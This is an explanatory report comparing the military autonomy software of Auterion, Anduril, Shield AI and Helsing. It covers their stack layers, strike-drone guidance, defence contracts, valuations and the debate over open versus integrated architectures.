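# Auterion, Anduril, Shield AI and Helsing: how their military autonomy software compares

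## What does each company's software do?

Military autonomy software lets drones, pilotless aircraft and uncrewed boats do some of their own steering, searching and planning. One person can then run several vehicles, and a vehicle can carry on when jamming cuts its radio. For decades, armed forces bought this software as part of a complete weapon. The company that built a missile also wrote its guidance code, and no one else modified it. Cheap drones, above all in the war in Ukraine, helped turn the software into a separate product. Auterion, Anduril, Shield AI and Helsing all sell it, but in quite different forms.

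Auterion, a Swiss-American company based in Arlington, Virginia, makes an operating system and small onboard computers for other firms' drones. Anduril, from California, sells drones, missiles, underwater vehicles and sensor towers, and connects them with its Lattice software. Shield AI, also from California, builds a surveillance aircraft, the V-BAT, and licenses its Hivemind software to other aircraft makers. Helsing, which started in Germany in 2021 as a pure software business, now also makes a strike drone, the HX-2, and is developing a combat jet.

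### The layers of an autonomy stack

An autonomy stack is the set of software layers that fly a vehicle, interpret its sensors, plan its mission and coordinate it with others.

Flight control is the lowest layer of the software, and it works without information about the flight's purpose. An autopilot reads gyroscopes, accelerometers and other sensors, estimates how the aircraft is moving, and corrects the motors or control surfaces many times a second.

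The next layer is navigation and perception. Navigation software works out where the vehicle is, usually from satellite signals, or from cameras and stored maps when those signals are jammed. Perception software identifies objects, such as trucks and tree lines, in camera or radar data. Terminal guidance, which depends on this layer, is onboard software that steers a drone to a selected target in the last part of its flight, even if the radio link is lost.

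Mission behaviour software, which the industry often calls mission autonomy, turns an order such as "search this valley" into a route and a series of actions, and changes the plan when something happens on the way. Coordination software does the same for a group of vehicles, dividing the ground or the targets among them and keeping them from hitting each other. The top layer is command software, which shows people a map and reports from many sensors and lets them give orders.

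Products can span more than one of these layers, and a single brand name often covers several. The distinction still matters because a buyer can in principle get each layer from a different firm. An open architecture has shared interfaces that let hardware and software from different suppliers connect, but its source code is not necessarily public. A vertically integrated company makes both the software and the vehicles or weapons that use it. Either arrangement can lead to vendor lock-in, in which a buyer depends on one supplier because switching would be slow or costly.

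### Auterion: an operating system for other people's drones

Auterion's software grew out of a student project. In 2008 Lorenz Meier, then at ETH Zurich, wanted to make drones fly by computer vision and found he would have to build both the electronics and the code himself. He recruited 14 fellow students. According to Auterion, their team, Pixhawk, won the indoor autonomy category of a European competition for small aircraft in 2009 and then released its software as open source.

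The project produced infrastructure that much of the drone industry still uses. MAVLink is a protocol for messages between ground stations, autopilots and other onboard computers. PX4 is flight control software, which the team rewrote from scratch in 2011 because the earlier design would not scale. Pixhawk became the name of the autopilot hardware. The non-profit Dronecode foundation, now part of the Linux Foundation, has been PX4's neutral host since 2014. Meier and Kevin Sartori founded Auterion in 2017 to turn this work into something companies could depend on, and the first Skynode followed in 2020.

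A Skynode is essentially a flight controller and a more powerful mission computer in one device, with built-in networking and video. AuterionOS runs on both, with a hardened version of PX4 on the flight controller and an operating system managed by Auterion on the mission computer, according to the PX4 project's documentation, *Auterion Skynode X*. Customers' applications run in a sandbox on the mission computer, separate from the flight-control code. The smaller Skynode S adds a processor for neural networks, which Auterion's *Skynode S* presents as the way to put computer vision on small, cheap drones.

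PX4, MAVLink and the Pixhawk hardware designs are open. PX4's permissive licence lets anyone reuse the code, including in closed products, as Auterion does. Auterion's current flight software is based on the community's PX4 version 1.17.0, according to its *APX4 3.4* release notes. The older *APX4 2.4.1* notes list the company's own additions separately from the inherited features, including automatic switching between economical and fast flight for aircraft that take off vertically. The managed system on the mission computer, the fleet tools and the swarm software are commercial products. Sartori told Elektor Magazine that PX4 is "only a tiny fraction" of the operating system.

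Auterion calls AuterionOS "vendor-independent", which is true of the airframe, since a force can change drone makers and keep the same software and controls. Switching away from Auterion is harder. An owner can replace Auterion's flight software with plain PX4, and the PX4 documentation says this generally works. But it warns that the owner may lose the settings for motors, batteries and sensors, along with features that rely on Auterion's code on the mission computer.

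Auterion launched Nemyx in September 2025 to add coordination to AuterionOS. The company says the app lets drones from different manufacturers act as one swarm (Auterion, 2025). Every drone in the swarm must run AuterionOS, but a compatible drone can join through a software upgrade, with no new hardware.

In *Auterion's CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy* (Biggs, 2026), Meier says that Auterion's systems rely heavily on peer-to-peer links. Each drone passes information directly to its neighbours instead of sending everything through a central server or ground station, so the drones can keep sharing data and avoiding one another if the ground station drops out. The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm* describes a human operator assigning objectives while the software handles navigation, formation, spacing and terminal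 guidance. The swarms in public demonstrations have been small. Janes reports 20 quadcopters of one type in Hawaii and ten drones of mixed types in Munich.

Nemyx is designed to work with the command software an army already has rather than replace it. DroneXL (2025) reported that at the Munich demonstration, Nemyx sent video and mission data to ATAK, a map application that soldiers run on phones and tablets, and also output data in a standard message format called cursor-on-target.

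### Anduril: two things called Lattice

Anduril calls both its command software and its vehicle autonomy software Lattice, so its products are hard to compare with other companies' unless the two are treated separately.

Anduril developed its command software first. An early Anduril product was a tower with cameras and radar for watching borders. Lattice took in the towers' data, used computer vision to tell a person or a vehicle from an animal, and showed the operator a single track on a map instead of a wall of video screens. The current version does the same with far more kinds of sensors and lets the operator send a drone or an interceptor in response. A networking component, Lattice Mesh, moves the data between sites and vehicles, so the shared picture does not have to be stored on one central server.

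Lattice's vehicle autonomy software runs on the vehicles themselves. Anduril began marketing it in 2023 as Lattice for Mission Autonomy, promising that one person could direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. It handles mission behaviour, coordination and much of the perception. The vehicles range from the Ghost, a small helicopter drone, and the Bolt, a quadcopter that a soldier can carry, to jet aircraft and submersibles. Because Anduril designs most of these vehicles, it can design the software and hardware to fit each other.

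Outside developers mostly work with the command side, through the Lattice software development kit. Anduril's developer documentation organises the data into entities, tasks and objects. An entity is anything worth putting on the map, such as a radar track, a friendly drone, a sensor or a zone. Its components include its position, its type and the source of the information. A task is an order to something that can carry it out, and an object is a file, such as an image. A company with its own radar writes a program that publishes each detection as an entity, which then appears beside Anduril's own detections. A drone maker writes a program that receives tasks, passes them to the drone's autopilot and reports progress.

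This is an open architecture in the sense defined above. The kit gives outside developers access to the shared picture and the tasking, while the autonomy code on Anduril's vehicles stays proprietary. A third-party drone that connects can receive tasks from Lattice, but its maker still has to supply the software for flight control, perception and most of the drone's behaviour.

### Shield AI: a pilot, and a workshop for building pilots

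Hivemind first ran on the Nova, a small quadcopter that explored the inside of buildings without satellite navigation or a pilot. Shield AI later put it on the V-BAT, which takes off and lands on its tail and mostly does surveillance. In 2025 the company announced the X-BAT, a much larger jet-powered aircraft designed around the same software.

On an aircraft, Hivemind uses the aircraft's state and sensor data to plan what to do, then sends commands to an autopilot that another developer may have written. Shield AI describes it as an AI pilot, which is a reasonable comparison in terms of the division of labour, since a human pilot also works through existing flight controls. The company's central claim is that an aircraft with Hivemind can continue its mission without satellite navigation, communications or a remote operator. Several aircraft running Hivemind can also work as a team.

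Shield AI licenses a separate set of tools, Hivemind Enterprise, to other firms. Forge is a development environment where engineers build behaviours and test them in simulation. EdgeOS runs those behaviours on board and connects them to a particular aircraft's sensors and autopilot. Shield AI also supplies Pilot, a set of ready-made behaviours, and Commander, a screen for operators. An aircraft maker can start with Pilot's behaviours instead of writing an AI pilot from scratch, add its own tactics and keep the result.

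Like Auterion, Shield AI supplies software to other manufacturers. Auterion started with the autopilot, built more software on top of it, and usually supplies the computer as well, whereas Shield AI's Hivemind is designed for aircraft that can already fly without it.

### Helsing: four products on different layers

Helsing's product page, *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, describes software that links reconnaissance to strikes for land forces. Altra merges live data from drones and human spotters into a common picture of targets, suggests which weapon to use on each target, and lets operators time artillery and strike drones to arrive together. It also corrects artillery fire automatically. Helsing says Altra already connects to the main European artillery systems, mortar launchers and other makers' drones, so it isn't limited to Helsing's own hardware.

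According to Janes, Altra also generates a flight plan for a swarm of drones, which soldiers then prepare and launch. The AI on board processes the sensor data in flight, and the results go up the chain of command through SitaWare, command software made by Systematic. Helsing's Maxwell Adams said this was "10 times faster" than having one operator fly one drone and review the pictures afterwards, which is a slow baseline.

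The HX-2 carries its own software. The 12 kg drone navigates without satellite signals by matching landmarks to stored maps, according to Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine*. It has to recognise its assigned target and then hit it. Niklas Köhler, Helsing's co-founder, told journalists that the last three seconds are the hardest, because the drone is diving fast through shifting wind at a target that may be moving. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports him as saying that calibrating such a system takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights. Helsing has wrecked about 30 drones a week in real flights for roughly two years. It uses these flights mainly to supply data for a simulator, which does the rest of the calibration.

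Helsing's Centaur is an AI pilot for air combat beyond visual range, where opponents fight by radar and missile without seeing each other. Helsing trained it by reinforcement learning through self-play, in which it fought simulated engagements against versions of itself and kept what worked. Helsing (2025) announced that, in test flights over the Baltic Sea in May and June 2025, Centaur manoeuvred a Saab Gripen E fighter and told the pilot when to fire, with a safety pilot able to take back control. According to Munich Startup, Helsing says Centaur is now the basis for the company's own uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa.

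Clarity, which Helsing launched on 11 November 2026, sits at the top of the stack. It combines sensor feeds, public sources, written reports and data from a unit's existing systems, and searches them for military equipment and positions. According to *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (Stanciuc, 2026), it runs hundreds of AI agents that share one body of evidence and a common scheme for how the data fit together. An operator reviews what the agents find, and Clarity then prepares the information a weapon needs. It runs on the customer's own servers. *Clarity* (Linnemann, 2026) adds that the software should connect to weapons from any manufacturer. Helsing has not yet disclosed any users, so these accounts describe how Clarity is designed to work.

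Altra and Clarity both handle the step where a detection becomes a target. They differ mainly in how early in the process they start. Altra is used to manage a fight with the drones and guns at hand, whereas Clarity starts with all the intelligence a headquarters holds, much of which never came from a drone.

### One mission, step by step

Suppose a unit wants to find armoured vehicles in a stretch of countryside and attack one of them.

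With Auterion's products, the search begins in Mission Control, an app for planning flights and controlling vehicles. AuterionOS flies each drone, and Nemyx coordinates the group. With Anduril's, an operator sets the task in Lattice, and the vehicle's own copy of Lattice works out how to do it. Shield AI's Hivemind could fly a V-BAT to do the search. Helsing's Altra would plan the flights, possibly for reconnaissance drones built by other companies, and Helsing's Clarity might have suggested where to look.

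Detection runs mostly on board the drone. On an Auterion drone, a separate app detects targets, and the company's manual, *Strike UI*, explains that outside developers can supply their own. The software that recognises a tank may therefore come from neither Auterion nor the drone's manufacturer. Anduril's Lattice combines a drone's detections with data from other sensors, and Helsing's Altra builds its target picture in a similar way.

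According to Auterion's manual, the operator selects a target in the video, orders the attack and can abort it. Helsing's HX-2, by contrast, can set out before its camera has found a target. It receives coordinates and a description of the target, flies to the area after the operator's launch command, and searches for the target itself. UAS Vision reports that the operator then confirms that the drone has found the right one.

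Terminal guidance handles the approach to the target. On the Shrike, a small drone from the Ukrainian maker Skyfall, Auterion's Skynode S and its software provide this guidance. The operator designates a target through the camera, and the drone flies into it with no further piloting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). Helsing's HX-2 and the armed version of Anduril's Bolt have comparable functions. Shield AI's V-BAT, on a surveillance flight, would pass the target's position to a separate weapon.

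If the radio link fails after the operator has chosen the target, the attack can continue. Auterion's *SLM-10* (2025), the datasheet for its strike drone design, lists continued execution after loss of the link as a feature, and Anduril makes the same claim for the Bolt. However, the operator can't abort the attack without a link. If the link fails earlier, a drone that follows Helsing's published sequence has a target description but no confirmation. Hivemind's selling point applies in that earlier phase, since it can keep an aircraft searching or bring it home. Nemyx can keep a group together as long as the drones can still communicate with one another. The command products (Lattice's map, Altra's ground station and Clarity) receive no new data from the disconnected vehicle until a connection returns.

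### Where the products compete

| | Auterion | Anduril | Shield AI | Helsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer covered | Flight control to coordination; basic operator controls | All layers on its own vehicles; shared picture and tasking for others | Navigation and perception to coordination; operator screen | All layers with the HX-2 and Altra; air-combat behaviour (Centaur); intelligence and command (Clarity) |
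| Own hardware | Skynode computers | Drones, missiles, submersibles, sensor towers | Nova, V-BAT; X-BAT announced | HX-2; CA-1 Europa in development |
| Third-party hardware | Its main business | Connects through the developer kit | Licensed to aircraft makers | Artillery and drones through Altra; Gripen E with Centaur |
| Main vehicle types | Small quadcopters and fixed-wing drones | Air, undersea and fixed ground systems | Surveillance drones and jets | Strike drones and combat jets |

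Lattice and Nemyx compete directly only in letting one person direct a group of drones. Lattice also maps radar tracks and sensors, which Nemyx doesn't do, but a small manufacturer can't install Lattice as the operating system that makes a cheap quadcopter fly. An army could run a Nemyx swarm under Lattice if someone wrote the software to connect them, and both companies publish the kind of interfaces this would need.

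Hivemind and Lattice overlap more directly on jets. The US Air Force chose Hivemind as mission autonomy for the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter. Anduril builds the aircraft and has its own mission software for it. Centaur is also designed for mission autonomy, so far on European aircraft.

At the command layer, Clarity and Altra compete with Lattice to turn sensor data into targets. Clarity's closest rival, however, is Maven, a system that Pentagon and NATO staffs already use, made by the American software company Palantir. Auterion competes with Helsing mainly through weapons that other companies make. A ministry that wants strike drones can order Helsing's HX-2 with its software already installed, or order a drone like the Shrike from its manufacturer and have Auterion's Skynode fitted.

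## Who buys the software, and how much capital does each company have?

In February 2026, Germany ordered Helsing's HX-2 strike drones for its own forces. Five months later, Bryan-Low (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Germany funds 50,000 strike drones for Ukraine, source says*, that Germany was also paying for 50,000 Shrike drones with Auterion's software, all for Ukraine. In both cases, Germany paid for drones with the software on board rather than buying the software separately, and most of the large contracts at all four companies follow the same pattern.

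### How each company earns its money

Auterion's customers mostly pay for the Skynode, a small computer with the company's software installed, which usually reaches an army inside a partner's drone. Lorenz Meier nevertheless said "We're software" in September 2025, when the company had just raised money (DroneXL, 2025). Auterion (2025) compares the Skynode's price to that of consumer electronics, so the company needs orders in the tens of thousands to earn much. Its first customers were commercial drone operators. It turned to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (Lunden, 2026), and the commercial business now comes second.

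Anduril sells complete systems. It pays for much of the development itself and then sells governments the finished product, whereas a traditional contractor usually waits for a government to fund development. This takes a lot of capital up front, which Anduril recovers only if a product grows into a large programme. Anduril generally sells its Lattice software with the hardware, though armed forces also buy it to connect equipment from other firms.

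Shield AI sells V-BATs and flies them for some customers as a paid service. It also licenses Hivemind to aircraft makers and governments. The licences cost little to supply once the software exists, but the income from them depends on other companies' aircraft going into production. For example, Shield AI's share of the YFQ-44A programme will grow only if the US Air Force orders the jet from Anduril in quantity. The X-BAT would give Shield AI a large aircraft of its own to sell, but for now it is an expense. In March 2026 the company expected the X-BAT's first test flight by the end of the year, according to Mathews (2026).

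Helsing earns money from strike drones, which it sells to Germany and supplies to Ukraine, and from software for aircraft that air forces already own. Germany chose Helsing and Saab in 2023 to add AI to the electronic warfare equipment of its Eurofighters. Helsing is also developing an aircraft, the CA-1 Europa, but has not yet produced one for sale. It gained a workforce experienced in building aircraft when it bought the German manufacturer Grob in 2025.

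### Auterion's orders for Ukraine

The Pentagon was Auterion's first very large customer. In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would deliver 33,000 "strike kits" to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon contract (Auterion, 2025). Each kit gives a manually flown drone terminal guidance with a range of up to a kilometre. Auterion had previously shipped only thousands of such systems. It had delivered all 33,000 kits by July 2026, according to Meier's *50,000 Drones. A new Era for Auterion and the whole Western industry*.

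The contract averages about $1,500 per kit. That figure includes everything the contract covers, which may be support as well as equipment, and isn't the price of a drone. Reuters later described the deal as one for 33,000 drones, but Auterion stated clearly in its announcement that these were kits for drones made by other companies.

The next order was for the Shrike, a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching the picture from its camera. Auterion (2026) announced on 13 July that it and Skyfall had started delivering 50,000 of them, each with a Skynode S. Meier puts the contract at about €90 million, or a little over $100 million. He says only that a European nation is paying and that Auterion's Munich team is handling the order. Skyfall confirmed to Reuters that Germany was involved, while the German defence ministry declined to comment. Germany is therefore very probably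 the buyer.

The price comes to about $2,000 per drone, or $2,050 by Meier's account, which includes ground control stations and programme overhead but not the warhead. He says the cheapest manually piloted Ukrainian models cost around $400, also without a warhead, so a Shrike that can finish its own attack costs roughly five times as much. Whether that is good value depends on how many more Shrikes hit their targets. American prices are higher. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones from 11 vendors in a $150 million round of its Drone Dominance programme, according to Sawers (2026), in *Auterion to equip 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones with precision guidance tech*. If all of that money went on drones, they cost $5,000 each.

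The difference of about $500 between the price of a finished Shrike and the price of a kit is not a reliable estimate of the airframe's cost, because the two contracts are a year apart and cover different extras. Auterion may also have charged less per Skynode for the larger order.

It is harder to tell how much of the Shrike money Auterion keeps. Breaking Defense's *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs* (2026) puts Auterion's revenue from the order at $100 million, nearly the full value of the contract. That would make sense if Auterion, which holds the contract, collects the full price and then pays Skyfall for the airframes. In that case, much of the revenue would go to Skyfall, and the order would add far more to Auterion's revenue than to its profit.

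Meier says Auterion will help deliver 100,000 drones from several manufacturers to Ukraine in 2026, a total that includes the 33,000 kits. The kits, the Shrikes and an order of more than 5,000 drones from a joint venture with the Ukrainian manufacturer Airlogix add up to about 88,000, though the joint venture's deliveries run into 2027. The rest must come from smaller contracts with other drone makers.

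Nearly all of this equipment goes to Ukraine, which pays for almost none of it. Auterion's sales therefore depend on American and German aid budgets, which could shrink however well the drones work. Auterion also names the British defence ministry and the German armed forces as customers, and Taiwan has adopted Skynode, but the company has announced no order from any of them on the scale of the orders for Ukraine.

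### Is Auterion now a drone maker?

Meier has said that Auterion always works with drone manufacturers and isn't one itself, according to Resilience Media. Its deal with Airlogix makes that claim harder to maintain. Auterion (2026) announced in February that the two companies were forming a joint venture "to manufacture AI-guided unmanned aerial systems" in Germany. The venture, Auterion Airlogix Joint Venture GmbH, received its first German contract on 14 April. Auterion (2026) gave the quantity as "thousands" but didn't give a price.

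Production near Munich had begun by early September, with a second site planned in eastern Germany. According to the dpa-AFX report *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026), the order covers more than 5,000 long-range strike drones, due by mid-2027. Airlogix supplies the hardware, and Auterion the operating system and other software. The two models are the medium-range Seth-X and the Anubis, which can fly up to 1,500 km. The February plan was more ambitious, with the venture building more than 5,000 drones a year, according to an Auterion representative who spoke to Janes (Rozouvan, *Auterion, Airlogix to produce 5,000 UASs annually as part of JV*).

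Neither the companies nor the ministry has published the value of the order, as Großwald's *Auterion Airlogix Starts Series Production of Seth-X and Anubis Strike Drones* notes. The dpa-AFX report cites industry sources for a figure of about €300 million, while *Airlogix and Auterion bag $300M AI-guided heavy strike drone deal* (Lunden, 2026) gives $300 million. At the exchange rate Reuters used in July, €300 million is about $342 million, so the two figures can't both be exact. If the euro figure is right, the average drone costs at most €60,000, which is more than 30 times the price of a Shrike. The Anubis presumably costs more than the Seth-X because it has a longer range and a 40 kg payload.

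Auterion and Skyfall then announced plans for a second joint venture on 20 November 2026, according to CPM Defence Network's *Auterion und Skyfall gründen Joint Venture* (2026). It is to build Shrikes at a new factory in Germany, and later interceptors and longer-range strike drones. The July order had already moved part of the work to Germany, where, according to Rozouvan, the Skynodes are installed. Meier presents the planned factory as a domestic source of drones for the German armed forces.

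Auterion's partners still supply the airframes in both ventures, so Meier's description is accurate in that narrow sense. But Auterion has a share in one business that makes drones under the Auterion name and plans to have a share in another. This could become awkward for its other customers, because a drone maker that installs Skynodes may end up bidding against a company that its software supplier partly owns.

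The joint ventures also bring Auterion closer to competing with Helsing, though Sawers wrote in July 2026 that the two weren't direct competitors. The first Airlogix contract is only for Ukraine, but Auterion says the drones also meet German requirements for munitions, so the venture could compete with Helsing's HX-2 for contracts.

### The other companies' contracts, and what a ceiling means

Many of the biggest figures in this industry are ceilings, the most a customer may spend under an agreement. The customer commits money only when it places an order, and spending under some agreements never comes near the ceiling.

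Anduril holds the largest agreement, which the US Army announced in March 2026. It is worth up to $20 billion and runs for five years, with an option for five more. It combines more than 120 separate arrangements for buying Anduril's hardware, software and services, so some of the $20 billion would replace purchases the Army was already making. Anduril's March 2025 agreement with the Marine Corps, for defending bases against small drones, also has a ceiling, of $642 million over ten years. The Australian government's September 2025 contract for the Ghost Shark, a large uncrewed submarine, is firmer because it commits A$1.7 billion (about US$1.1 billion) over five years to buy, maintain and further develop a fleet of them.

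Shield AI's contracts are much smaller. The US Coast Guard chose it in 2024 to provide V-BAT surveillance flights from its ships, in a deal worth up to $198 million.

Germany's first order for Helsing's HX-2 strike drone is worth about €269 million. The defence ministry can order more later, up to a cap that parliament set when it approved the deal. Germany also gave a contract to Stark, a younger German company with a competing drone, so Helsing can't count on getting all of the later orders. Helsing announced in February 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 6,000 HX-2s, after an earlier order for 4,000 of a simpler model.

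| Supplier | Buyer and date | Order | Value | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion | Pentagon, for Ukraine, July 2025 | 33,000 strike kits | $50 million | Contract value |
| Auterion and Skyfall | European state, probably Germany, for Ukraine, July 2026 | 50,000 Shrike drones | About €90 million | Contract value, from Auterion |
| Auterion Airlogix | Germany, for Ukraine, April 2026 | More than 5,000 strike drones | About €300 million | Industry sources |
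| Anduril | US Army, March 2026 | Hardware, software and services | Up to $20 billion | Ceiling |
| Anduril | Australia, September 2025 | Ghost Shark fleet | A$1.7 billion | Five-year commitment |
| Shield AI | US Coast Guard, 2024 | V-BAT flights | Up to $198 million | Ceiling |
| Helsing | Germany, February 2026 | HX-2 strike drones | About €269 million | First order |

Auterion's three orders seem reasonably large compared with Helsing's and Shield AI's. The Airlogix order, if the sources are right, is worth slightly more than Germany's first order for Helsing's HX-2. But unlike Helsing and Shield AI, Auterion shares the money from its Airlogix and Shrike orders with the companies that build the airframes.

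### Capital and valuations

A private company's valuation is the price investors put on the whole company when they buy part of it. It reflects their expectations, and only the money raised adds to what the company can spend.

| Company | Latest completed round | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | May 2026 | $5 billion | $61 billion |
| Helsing | July 2026 | $1.8 billion | $18 billion |
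| Shield AI | March 2026 | $1.5 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Auterion | September 2025 | $130 million | Just over $600 million |

Anduril raised 38 times as much as Auterion, at about 100 times the valuation. Much of the funding gap follows from the companies' business models. Anduril is building a very large factory in Ohio, Helsing crashes drones every week to calibrate its guidance software, and Shield AI is developing a jet. Auterion, which had about 300 employees in September 2026, has mostly left such costs to its partners. The German factories may change that, depending on how much of the joint ventures' investment Auterion has to provide.

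All four have found investors easily. Anduril's valuation doubled in less than a year, from $30.5 billion in June 2025, and Shield AI's more than doubled in its latest funding round, according to Mathews. Sawers describes Helsing as Europe's most valuable privately held defence company.

According to Auterion's announcement, $25 million of the $130 million the company raised was "non-dilutive" capital, which leaves the existing owners' stakes intact. The investment firm Rochefort provided this $25 million with backing from the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, so the US government helped to finance a company that it also buys from. Bessemer Venture Partners led the round, and earlier backers including Lakestar and Mosaic Ventures took part. *Auterion Raises $130M on a Valuation ‘North of $600M’* (Lunden, 2025) attributes the valuation to a source close to the company. Auterion's other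 investors include Rheinmetall, a large German arms manufacturer that also works with Auterion on drone software, and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the US intelligence agencies.

Auterion may raise a larger round. In February 2026 several sources told Lunden that the company was considering raising $200 million at a valuation of more than $1.2 billion. A spokesperson acknowledged interest from investors but said that Auterion was "not fundraising at the moment". Both accounts can be true, because the sources expected investors to approach Auterion. In July the company declined to comment, and it has announced no new round since. Its $600 million valuation is therefore more than a year old and predates the Airlogix and Shrike contracts.

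### What investors pay for a dollar of revenue

A company's valuation divided by its annual revenue roughly indicates how much growth investors expect. The ratio is only as accurate as the revenue figure, which is often an estimate for private companies.

Meier said in September 2025 that Auterion was "close to" $100 million in revenue, though it isn't clear whether he meant a completed year or the current pace of sales. The company's valuation, just above $600 million, was about six times that. In the February reports, Lunden's sources expected signed contracts to double revenue to $200 million in 2026. The possible valuation of $1.2 billion is also about six times that revenue, but the revenue was a projection, and no investor has yet paid that price.

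Actual revenue for 2026 could differ considerably from the projected $200 million. The Shrike order alone would provide half of that amount if Auterion records the full contract price. The Airlogix order could add a lot or a little, depending on whether Auterion counts the joint venture's sales as its own. The company doesn't disclose its annual revenue.

Anduril said that its revenue roughly doubled in 2024, to about $1 billion. Its $30.5 billion valuation in June 2025 was about 30 times that revenue. At the same ratio, a $61 billion valuation would require about $2 billion in annual revenue. The comparison with Auterion is loose, because Anduril's figure is for a completed year and Auterion's may not be, but a fivefold gap is too wide for accounting to explain. Investors expected Anduril to grow much faster or for much longer, most likely because of large government programmes.

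At Anduril's ratio of valuation to annual revenue, which is 30, Helsing would need revenue of $600 million a year to match its valuation, and Shield AI would need about $420 million. At Auterion's ratio of six, they would need $3 billion and $2.1 billion. Germany's first HX-2 order is worth roughly $307 million in total, and Helsing will not receive all of it in one year.

Accounts of Auterion's profits also differ. Meier said in September 2025 that the company had become cash flow positive, with more money coming in than going out. Lunden later reported that it had not been profitable at the time of that round. Both can be true if, for example, a customer pays in advance for kits the company has yet to build. By February 2026 Lunden's sources were describing Auterion as profitable, and in September a company spokesperson told dpa-AFX the same.

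## Do open systems work better than integrated ones?

A defence ministry that orders thousands of drones also chooses which company will update their software for years. It can buy software that runs on vehicles from many manufacturers, such as AuterionOS or Shield AI's Hivemind, or an integrated weapon such as Helsing's HX-2. Analysts disagree about which is better. No one appears to have tested the two approaches side by side, so the evidence comes from company demonstrations, a few government trials, leaked documents and soldiers in Ukraine.

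### The argument for open architectures

Linus Terhorst, who studies the defence industry at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, argues for open architectures in RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* (2026). NATO forces already exchange targets and call on each other's weapons, and he expects them to want the same from drone swarms, which is easier if every country's vehicles connect through common interfaces. In Ukraine, many kinds of drones and munitions already connect to shared networks such as DELTA, a data system that commanders open on laptops, tablets and phones. Even with common interfaces, two countries' algorithms may interpret the same data differently, and the allies would need a way to settle the conflict.

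Open interfaces could also help expand drone production in wartime. European forces buy few drones in peacetime, sometimes too few even for training, so manufacturers struggle to maintain large factories and skilled workforces. Terhorst suggests that makers of civilian goods could switch to drones in a crisis, because cheap drones are fairly simple to build. They could do so quickly only if they had access to the interfaces that connect a new drone to military networks.

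Auterion's deliveries to Ukraine lend some support to the case for open systems. Lorenz Meier had promised to deliver the Pentagon's 33,000 kits by the end of 2025, according to *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (Katsimon, 2025). By mid-January Auterion said it had shipped more than 30,000. It could grow that fast partly because other companies built the airframes. But a small computer is also easier to mass-produce than a whole drone, and Auterion's partners were already making drones.

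Open architectures also help small firms, which can specialise in building an airframe or hull and get the autonomy software elsewhere. Terhorst gives the example of Kraken Technology Group, which builds uncrewed boats and works with Auterion on swarming. His commentary draws on a private roundtable that included industry representatives, so some of its ideas may come from companies with a commercial interest in the question.

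### Lock-in to a software supplier

Terhorst names Auterion and Shield AI as companies that could supply the common software, with relatively mature products and existing ties to hardware makers. He also raises the usual objection that a government that gives one of them a long contract may come to depend on it to maintain and extend the whole architecture. That dependence grows as more AI functions and outside applications rely on the architecture, and the supplier then has less reason to keep improving its software.

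Britain has dealt with this in its combat management systems by keeping the intellectual property and periodically making the contractor compete for the work again. The US Navy and Johns Hopkins University went further and developed an autonomy architecture for uncrewed vessels with public money. Terhorst doubts that full government ownership would work widely, because governments often lack the engineers and research budgets are politically easy to cut. He would let companies own the software while governments set modular standards and regularly hold new competitions.

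A new competition only puts pressure on a supplier if the customer could realistically leave. For a fleet of long-lived vehicles, leaving Auterion might mean replacing a computer in every one. The problem is smaller with strike drones, because an army uses them up and can fit a different system in the next batch, although it would still have to retrain its operators.

John Biggs, a journalist who covers defence start-ups, is more sceptical. In Biggs (2025), *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions*, he points to the industry's long history of "open ecosystems that quietly drift into de facto lock-in". He argues that whoever controls the software updates and the flow of data has leverage over everyone else. NATO's common data links have also fractured as countries bought equipment on different schedules and protected their own industries. Biggs's point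 about control applies to Auterion because every drone in a Nemyx swarm must run AuterionOS.

### The argument for integration

A strike drone's accuracy depends on its camera, motors, airframe and code together. A company that makes all four can test the whole weapon and change whichever part caused a miss, without waiting for a partner to agree. Terhorst accepts that closed systems can optimise performance within one family of vehicles.

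The customer of an integrated system also knows which company to contact about problems. A Ukrainian HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk has a support chat with Helsing, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The unit's senior sergeant, Oleksandr Karpyuk, told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first, but the company listened to feedback and improved it.

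Integration also gives a company control of production. It can redesign a part and change the assembly line at the same time, and no outside airframe maker can hold up deliveries. But it has to pay for the factory and keep it in use.

Auterion can offer some of this too. The Shrike contract is with Auterion itself, so the buyer can hold one company responsible even though Skyfall makes the airframe. Auterion's joint ventures also bring it closer to production.

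Anduril is also hard to classify as open or integrated. Technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote in *Anduril*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, that the company's release of the Lattice developer kit mattered far more to the US military's future than a new weapon would. If he is right, much of Anduril's importance lies in connecting equipment that other companies make.

### Two rivals' software on one jet

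The US Air Force has deliberately mixed suppliers in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. It chose the mission software separately from the aircraft and put Shield AI's Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A.

In February 2026, Shield AI and Anduril announced a flight of Anduril's YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) describes how the jet took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and carried out a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's Lattice, repeated the tasks and landed. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind completed every test point.

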